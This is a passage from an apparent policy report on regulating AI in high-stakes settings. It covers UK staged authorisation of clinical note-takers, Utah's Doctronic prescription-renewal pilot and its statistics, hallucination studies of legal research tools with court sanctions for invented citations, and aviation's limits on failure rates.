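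The TORTUS results support the idea, since only real consultations revealed how little the Context Guardrail did in ordinary use. But staff probably check a product most carefully during supervised use, while it is new and they know someone is watching. If their attention later fades, the evidence from that stage will overstate how many errors they catch. The MHRA would therefore need to measure this again after granting full permission.

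The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, in place of a single approval. The public would be able to look up safety information about particular devices, including reported incidents. The NHS England summarising tool shows how such monitoring could work. Its developers plan to continuously track measures such as hallucination and completeness, and to use the same measures to decide whether a planned change, such as a new underlying LLM, can go ahead. They would block any change that misses a threshold.

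The Commission recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, including fines for manufacturers that break the law, because monitoring achieves little if nobody can act on the results. It also proposes that contracts divide responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals, so that frontline staff do not carry all of it. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB particularly welcomed a proposal for guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, in the design and testing of AI devices.

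The recommendations' effect on products like TORTUS depends on how the law defines a medical device. The Commission observed that many AI products enter the market as self-declared Class I devices, which leaves their risks poorly understood, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration. Under the July guidance, a simple note-taker does not even need to be self-registered. Unless the government changes the definition or creates separate rules for simple note-takers, staged authorisation and the MHRA's new powers over devices will not apply to them.

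## Utah's pilot of prescription renewal by AI

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that would eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at the case, whereas TORTUS writes a draft that a doctor has to sign. The patients already take the drug and need another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. State law reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals, so Utah first had to waive some of its rules.

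### The rules Utah waived

Utah's legislature created an AI policy office in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox. The office can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's renewal service opened in January 2026.

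Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not treat a renewal by the system as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals for patients they have never dealt with. Privacy law and federal law still apply, and patients can still sue.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. Utah later removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, which leaves 190. A renewal works like this:

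1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. Software checks a national pharmacy database, Surescripts, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
3. A chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends renewal or escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician.

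The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. It must escalate when a case is complex, when information conflicts or when the drug may be causing problems. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

### Where the 99% comes from

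Under the heading "Accurate Answers", Doctronic advertises "99.2% treatment plan alignment" with board-certified clinicians on its website. The figure comes from a study in which company scientists compared the system's conclusions in 500 online urgent-care visits with those of the doctors who had handled them. The treatment plans matched in 496 visits (99.2%), but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. The company's proposal to Utah, which forms part of the agreement, also cites the study.

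The first figure can be so much higher because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment. If a doctor diagnoses a cold and the system diagnoses mild bronchitis, both may recommend rest and fluids. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of them, so a mismatch is not always the system's mistake.

The study tested urgent-care cases, not renewals. As with Workado's detector, the score was real but came from a different task. An urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and can describe it. A renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription, including changes the patient may not know about, such as declining kidney function. Deseret News (2026) reports that these 500 urgent-care cases were the data Doctronic shared with Utah's regulators.

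*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state can fairly reply that the first phase was a safe way to collect that data, because a physician checked every renewal before it took effect, but this defence does not apply to renewals made without that check.

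### Three phases and 250 cases

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in steps, much like the staged authorisation later proposed in the UK:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the pilot differ on these figures. For example, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

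If physicians find no wrong renewals among the 250 patients in the first phase, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the 3/n rule. At that rate, the next 1,000 patients would receive about 12 wrong renewals, and some might take the drug for days before a physician reviewed the decision. If the second phase were also free of errors, the bound for all 1,250 patients would fall to 0.24%.

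In the third phase, most errors would go unseen. If the system issued 2,000 renewals a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample would contain, on average, one of the 20 errors, and a 10% sample would contain two. Samples of this size would eventually reveal a sharp rise in the error rate, but they would protect few of the patients who received wrong renewals.

The agreement specifies what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no figure that the system must reach in the first phase. The company needs the office's approval to move to the second phase.

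Utah has since changed the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within it. This is an improvement because the old threshold of 250 patients, spread over 192 drugs, would average 1.3 patients per drug, so the system could have passed the first phase without handling any blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the new rule requires 2,250 prescriptions in total.

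There would still be little evidence on each drug. The class that contains blood thinners has five drugs. If each accounted for 50 of the 250 prescriptions and none was wrong, the upper bound on the error rate for any one drug would be about 6%. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the test slightly. Doctronic reports that many users return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, and if a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, all of that patient's renewals may be wrong for the same reason.

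### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages would give:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| – first physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| – first or second physician agreed (97% of these) | 698 |
| System escalated the case (28%) | 280 |
| – physician found the escalation appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
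| – physician found it overly cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the data came from 250 requests, for example, the system would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of first-physician agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 95% because of sampling error alone.

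The 97% agreement rate includes every case in which either of two physicians approved the renewal. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first did not approve, usually because the first wanted more information, such as a blood test. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 622 of the 720, or 86%.

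*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This comparison would be useful, because no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. But readers cannot check it from the published percentages, because they include a second opinion only on disputed cases.

The first physician agreed with the system's handling of about 85% of all requests (655 + 193 = 848 of 1,000). A program that renewed everything would have scored about 74%, assuming the physicians would have renewed the 87 cases they thought the system need not have escalated. The system therefore did some useful sorting, though the 91% figure overstates how much.

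An unnecessary escalation delays the patient and takes up a physician's time, while a wrong renewal could cause a bleed. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned system would need new evidence. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which vendors change a product after it has been accepted and the changes don't get the original level of scrutiny.

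The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds some evidence on harm. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

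### Why agreement is not correctness

The reviewing physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered to decide whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information was incomplete, the AI and the physician could reach the same wrong decision.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew metformin, a diabetes drug that can be dangerous when the kidneys fail. Twenty of them now have kidney disease too severe to take it safely, but they don't know this or don't mention it. The pharmacy database shows only that they have collected their pills on time. The system recommends all 1,000 renewals, and the physicians, who see the same answers and database entries, approve them all. The physicians agree with the system 100% of the time, although 2% of the renewals are wrong.

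Automation bias may also sway a physician who sees the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment. Doctronic pays the physicians whose approvals help decide whether the pilot advances. There is no evidence that the payment influenced them, but a regulator would not normally let an applicant's employees evaluate its product.

Measuring agreement is still useful because it can reveal faulty reasoning, such as missing an interaction between two drugs that the patient did mention. If physicians rejected a third of the renewals, they would have reason enough to stop the pilot. Testing whether renewals are right would require independent physicians to review the patient's full health record and decide without seeing the system's answer. Researchers could then follow the patients to see who came to harm.

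### The state's memorandum on health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered the missing information in May 2026. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) calls a patient's health record "a clinical narrative" and the pharmacy database "a fill record". The health record may contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and hospital letters, including instructions to stop the drug, none of which the pharmacy database reliably contains.

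The office considered three options. It could allow a renewal only if Doctronic had obtained the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free video appointment. It could have Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients declined them. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second option.

One argument was that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. But the memorandum itself weakens this argument. It names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes requiring blood tests to renew the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone and three medicines that prevent clots.

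The office also argued that a strict rule would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than ordinary care. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own files. The argument is reasonable as a matter of fairness between providers, but the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

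Access was another concern, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who cannot renew a drug may stop taking it. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But the strict option would not have shut out people without a doctor, since they could have taken the free video appointment. It would have excluded those who refused both, and it would have used physicians' time that the pilot is meant to save.

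Finally, the office wanted to learn how the system performs on ordinary patients and why some people decline to share their records. Their reasons won't show whether the patients who declined received the wrong drug.

For the riskier medicines, the office proposed much stricter conditions. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as aspirin, and planned operations, and escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any of these. The first renewal would last 30 days, and patients would have to see a physician after about 90 days and every six months after that. The system could not renew short courses of steroids.

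The memorandum also objects to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited many claims to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The state now reports that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

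### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share the pilot's results with the board.

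Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. Blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the office could change or cancel it at any time. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates and help assess future proposals.

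Their reply is convincing about the most obvious danger in the first phase, that a machine would prescribe unchecked. But they do not address information that both the physician and the system lack, and they say little about what evidence would justify ending the physician's prior approval. The American College of Physicians objected on that last point, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and criticised the reliance on company studies from settings unlike the one where patients use the product.

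In response to the dispute, the office and the board set up a joint working group, and the office began an independent review of Doctronic's data. The review's usefulness depends on what the reviewers see. If they check only whether the company counted its physicians' answers correctly, they will confirm the 91% without learning how many renewals were wrong.

### The FDA's position

In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's system does not fit neatly under either authority. Its executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to Utah, and they would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

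In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether the product in a newer pilot is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before patients used it. Both questions apply equally to Doctronic. The case for calling Doctronic's system a device becomes stronger with each phase. While a physician approves every renewal, the system resembles a tool that supports a doctor's decision, but later it makes the decision itself.

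Utah maintains that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, which Perrone describes as a hands-off approach. The FDA has not publicly resolved whether the system needs its approval, and the discussion paper it published a month later did not do so. The pilot therefore operates without a federal finding that the system is safe, and Utah's waiver would not protect Doctronic if the FDA later decided that approval was needed.

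### The expansion of October 2026

Utah widened the programme before publishing any independent findings on renewals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported new pilots on 5 October 2026. One company, August AI, will renew prescriptions, and another, Expect Fitness, will design pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither had started when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

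The biggest step is Nolla Health's pilot, whose system issues first prescriptions for acne. It assesses photographs of the patient's face and chooses from pre-approved treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. If the first phase had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3%, higher than Doctronic's 1.2%.

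Unlike a renewal, a first prescription requires a diagnosis, but a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. The pilot covers only creams and similar treatments for adults, and excludes severe acne and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. A higher bound is easier to accept when the likely errors are mild and reversible.

Nolla also advertises that clinicians accept more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. This agreement rate at least concerns the company's own task, but a clinician who saw the same photograph could miss the same problem.

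The state's published conditions for the newer pilots are stricter than the original ones for Doctronic. To leave the first stage, a system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription. Doctronic's 91% agreement figure would fall below the 95% threshold but its 97% figure would meet it, so the rule needs to specify whose agreement counts. A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and returns the system to full physician review.

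Doctronic's agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the office must decide whether it can continue after that. The company was still in its first phase in the summer. Keeping it there limited the risk to patients, but Utah learned nothing about how the system performs without a physician's prior approval.

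## Legal research tools and invented citations in court

In the United States, no authority tests AI legal research tools before lawyers use them, and a judge who receives a brief doesn't ask for the tool's error rate. The lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for every statement in it. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, this duty follows from Rule 11 of the federal court rules and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. It applies even when the citation came from a product made for lawyers.

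Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of 4 December 2026. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that do not exist. She admitted that she had not checked enough, but denied using generative AI for that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from. Without deciding whether AI was involved, the court struck out the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her for possible discipline, because lawyers have a duty to verify their sources whether or not they use AI.

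A rule of this kind also covers tools that no regulator would have thought to certify. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search.

### Testing the "hallucination-free" tools

Most American lawyers search for cases on Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, or on LexisNexis. Both companies sell AI tools that retrieve legal documents and use them to answer questions, as SmartGuideline does with medical guidance. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

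In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. People with legal training graded the answers by hand.

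A response counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or answered correctly without citing any authority.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
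| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI was less reliable than Lexis+ AI despite a similar hallucination rate, because it rarely gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging about 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database.

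LexisNexis could defend its "hallucination-free" slogan only by defining hallucination very narrowly. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. The answer met the advertised standard because the cited case exists. The researchers point out that a tool could meet the same standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

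The vendors objected to the results. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never sees. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis said its data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. LexisNexis also said it promised genuine linked citations, "not perfection". The study's first version left out Westlaw's main tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access.

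Thomson Reuters was right that the percentages do not describe ordinary use, and Magesh and colleagues say they were not estimating the everyday rate. They chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising implied, and hard questions are fair for that purpose.

Writing for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people should talk about "errors" and consider how much harm they do. This is reasonable, because the study did not grade severity.

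### Newer tests

These results are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August.

The newest independent test of the two companies' tools is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026). It tested tools that compare state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave fewer wrong "yes" answers but missed 71% of the laws.

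The test probably makes the commercial tools look somewhat worse than they are. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The answer key also had gaps, although government lawyers had spent months compiling it. Correcting the key raised the score of STARA, a tool some of the researchers had helped build, from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial products.

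AI tools do better on general research questions. LawNext (2025) reports on a test by the company Vals AI in which three smaller legal tools and ChatGPT answered 79% to 81% of 210 questions accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers who researched by hand. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication.

Whether hallucinations are counted per claim or per answer matters as much here as it does in medicine. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems built by researchers. When one that combined keyword search with GPT-5 answered questions about the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or false. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or false claim. Across all eight systems and two bodies of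 law, the share of answers with a hallucination ranged from 8% to 48%.

### Invented cases and misused ones

An invented case is easy to expose, because anyone who looks it up finds nothing. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that now help people check whether a cited case exists.

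Checking that a case exists will not catch a real case cited for something it does not say. The Stanford researchers got an answer from Westlaw's tool that misstated the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. According to the answer, a lender that receives a fraudulent borrower's collateral has recovered part of the loan money. The court had ruled the opposite. Because the case is real and on the same subject, a reader has to open it and understand the ruling to find the mistake. Other answers from the tools presented one party's argument as the court's decision, or relied on a ruling that a later court had overturned.

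*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) then listed in the main database of court cases involved a real source that did not support the claim. The true share is probably higher, because these errors are harder to notice.

Demir also tested what models do when the right source is missing. He gave them passages from court opinions and asked which of several rulings the court was citing. In 1,670 questions, he replaced the correct ruling with a similar one and added the option "none of these". Six LLMs still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so the strongest ones may well do better. Still, the result fits Kalai's argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing.

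When the best LLM's answer was accepted only if a second, much cheaper model agreed, its wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. However, the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. An unnecessary look-up takes a lawyer minutes, but a wrong citation can lead to a disciplinary hearing.

### What a count of 2,334 cases means

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the database that Demir used. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It does not try to cover all fake citations.

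People often misread the number of entries in the database as a count of punished lawyers. When Vaquill analysed the database in October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded a fine or only a warning.

The count of bad filings can't give us an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings were prepared with AI. For example, 2,000 bad filings would be 1% of 200,000 but only 0.01% of 20 million. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. It can rise because more people use AI, even while the tools improve.

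### A penalty of $110,000

As of October, the largest penalty against American lawyers in the database came from a federal court in Oregon, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, which are the figures Voss gives for a penalty of that size. Searching for each case was enough to show that it did not exist.

The lawyers then made matters worse. Vaquill reports that they deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. This made the brief harder to check, since a claim without a citation gives the reader nothing to look up. In December 2025 the court ruled that the deletion was no correction and called it a cover-up. After a second order, in March 2026, the total came to $110,204. (The database combines fines with awards of legal fees.)

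Most penalties are far smaller. The median was $3,000 among American entries that involved a lawyer and listed a dollar amount. Judges punish concealment more harshly than the original mistake. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty. The court told lawyers who discover an error to alert it and the other side immediately and disclose the source of the error.

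### Do sanctions work?

Courts and bar bodies are adding rules, though most restate the existing duty. Demir reports that the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and rulings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their sources exist and are accurate, which would cover misused cases as well as invented ones. One federal appeals court considered and rejected a special certificate for AI use.

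The *Mata* fine was news around the world, but it did not stop lawyers from citing invented cases. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026, though the spread of AI probably explains much of the rise. Some lawyers repeated the mistake even after being caught. Masnick reported on the website Techdirt in June 2026 that a campaign group's lawyers had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

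The quarterly number of cases has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits mainly better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. Fear of sanctions may also have helped, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Nor do they show whether errors have shifted from invented cases to misused real ones, which fewer people would notice.

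A small fine gives people little reason to check the cases they cite. Suppose reading every case cited in a brief takes a lawyer three hours, worth $900. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would save money only if skipping it carried more than a 30% chance of being fined. Lawyers also risk suspension and a ruined reputation, which give them a much stronger reason to check. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and are less able to check. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they may describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which then carries over into the model's answer.

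A lawyer who does not check citations harms other people first. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a New York judge lists the time and money wasted by the court and the opposing party, and the harm to judges whose names are falsely attached to invented opinions. The client can also be harmed. In the Nebraska case, the court removed arguments from a criminal defendant's appeal because of the lawyer's mistake.

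### Errors that somebody can look up

Holding lawyers responsible for invented cases works fairly well because several people can catch the mistake in time. Court decisions are public, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look for errors, and the judge can strike out a citation before ruling. If a false citation influences a judgment, a higher court can sometimes correct it.

Science also has public records, but nobody is paid to challenge a paper's references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

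Legal work similarly loses its protection when no capable opponent checks it, and a contract or a letter of advice may never reach a court. Some courtroom material, such as a victim's account of her feelings, can't be checked in a law library either. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep.

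Omissions are even harder to detect. If a research tool misses the precedent that would have won the case, the omission adds no false statement to the brief, so the lawyer who signs it has nothing to verify. Lexis+ AI's 71% rate of missed laws would leave such gaps. Lawyers may also check less as the tools improve, which is the same automation bias that worries the regulators of TORTUS.

Relying on opposing counsel to catch errors and on penalties afterward, as courts do with invented citations, would be a poor substitute for testing the hospital chatbot before sale. A nurse may give a wrong dose before anyone checks it, and compensating the family later would not undo the overdose.

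Even in law, this oversight model puts little pressure on the companies that make the tools. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel for a brief that contained errors. The appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal technology providers carry this risk, but the duty to check was still the lawyer's. A vendor could face action over false advertising, as Pieces did in Texas, but it does not have to publish an error rate.

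Bar associations expect lawyers to understand the risks of the tools they use. Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that no legal AI company had published the information lawyers need to do this, so a careful lawyer had to check every claim by hand and lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. Demir suggests that tests of legal AI report how often a tool cites a source when none applies, and how often it declines to cite one when one does. A law firm could ask for both figures before buying a tool.

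## Civil aviation: approval where a failure can kill

Courts can leave much of the checking until after a lawyer has made a mistake, but an aviation authority has to decide before an aircraft carries passengers. It sets numerical limits on how often failures may happen, and the limits get stricter as the possible harm grows. Engineers list what could go wrong with each system on the aircraft and put every failure in a class. For large airliners, European and American guidance works with roughly these limits:

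| Class | What the failure could do | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (for reference) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

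The last figure comes from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each may occur at no more than a hundredth of that rate, or once per billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system exactly at this limit still has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such systems, there would be about ten catastrophic failures on average over the same period. They also point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more informative than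 a rate per hour.

### Three billion hours

By the 3/n rule, a test would need about 3 billion hours of realistic flying without a catastrophic failure to support the limit at 95% confidence. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years, and 1,000 aircraft would take about 340.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether methods that predict a program's reliability from how quickly testers find and fix its bugs could close the gap. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they studied,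 this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

They found one exception, where a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. Testers could then reach the target in about 16 months. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't help an aircraft maker. It wouldn't help the hospital chatbot much either, because a clinician needs far longer than a tenth of a second to judge an answer.

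Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's beliefs and update them with evidence. For an observer who begins with no opinion about a program that then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone who tests for 1,000 hours and expects a million more without a fault must have been almost as confident of that before the test.

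Other evidence provides only limited assurance. If a company's last 20 products all met the target, the same kind of calculation gives a 95% chance (21/22) that the next one will, which is far too low where a failure can kill. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right for real conditions. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some software may be reliable enough, but argue that nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

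Both papers are more than 30 years old, and simulation is now much cheaper. If 10,000 computers each simulated flights at 1,000 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. That would solve the problem of time, but the conditions would still need to be realistic, and a simulator contains only those that somebody thought to include. The Context Guardrail in TORTUS worked in simulation but made no measurable difference in clinics.

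### What authorities rely on instead

Aviation authorities therefore do not ask software makers to prove a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason from DO-178, the industry's software standard: "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The limit of one in a billion does not cover software faults, which the authorities try to prevent by controlling how companies write the software.

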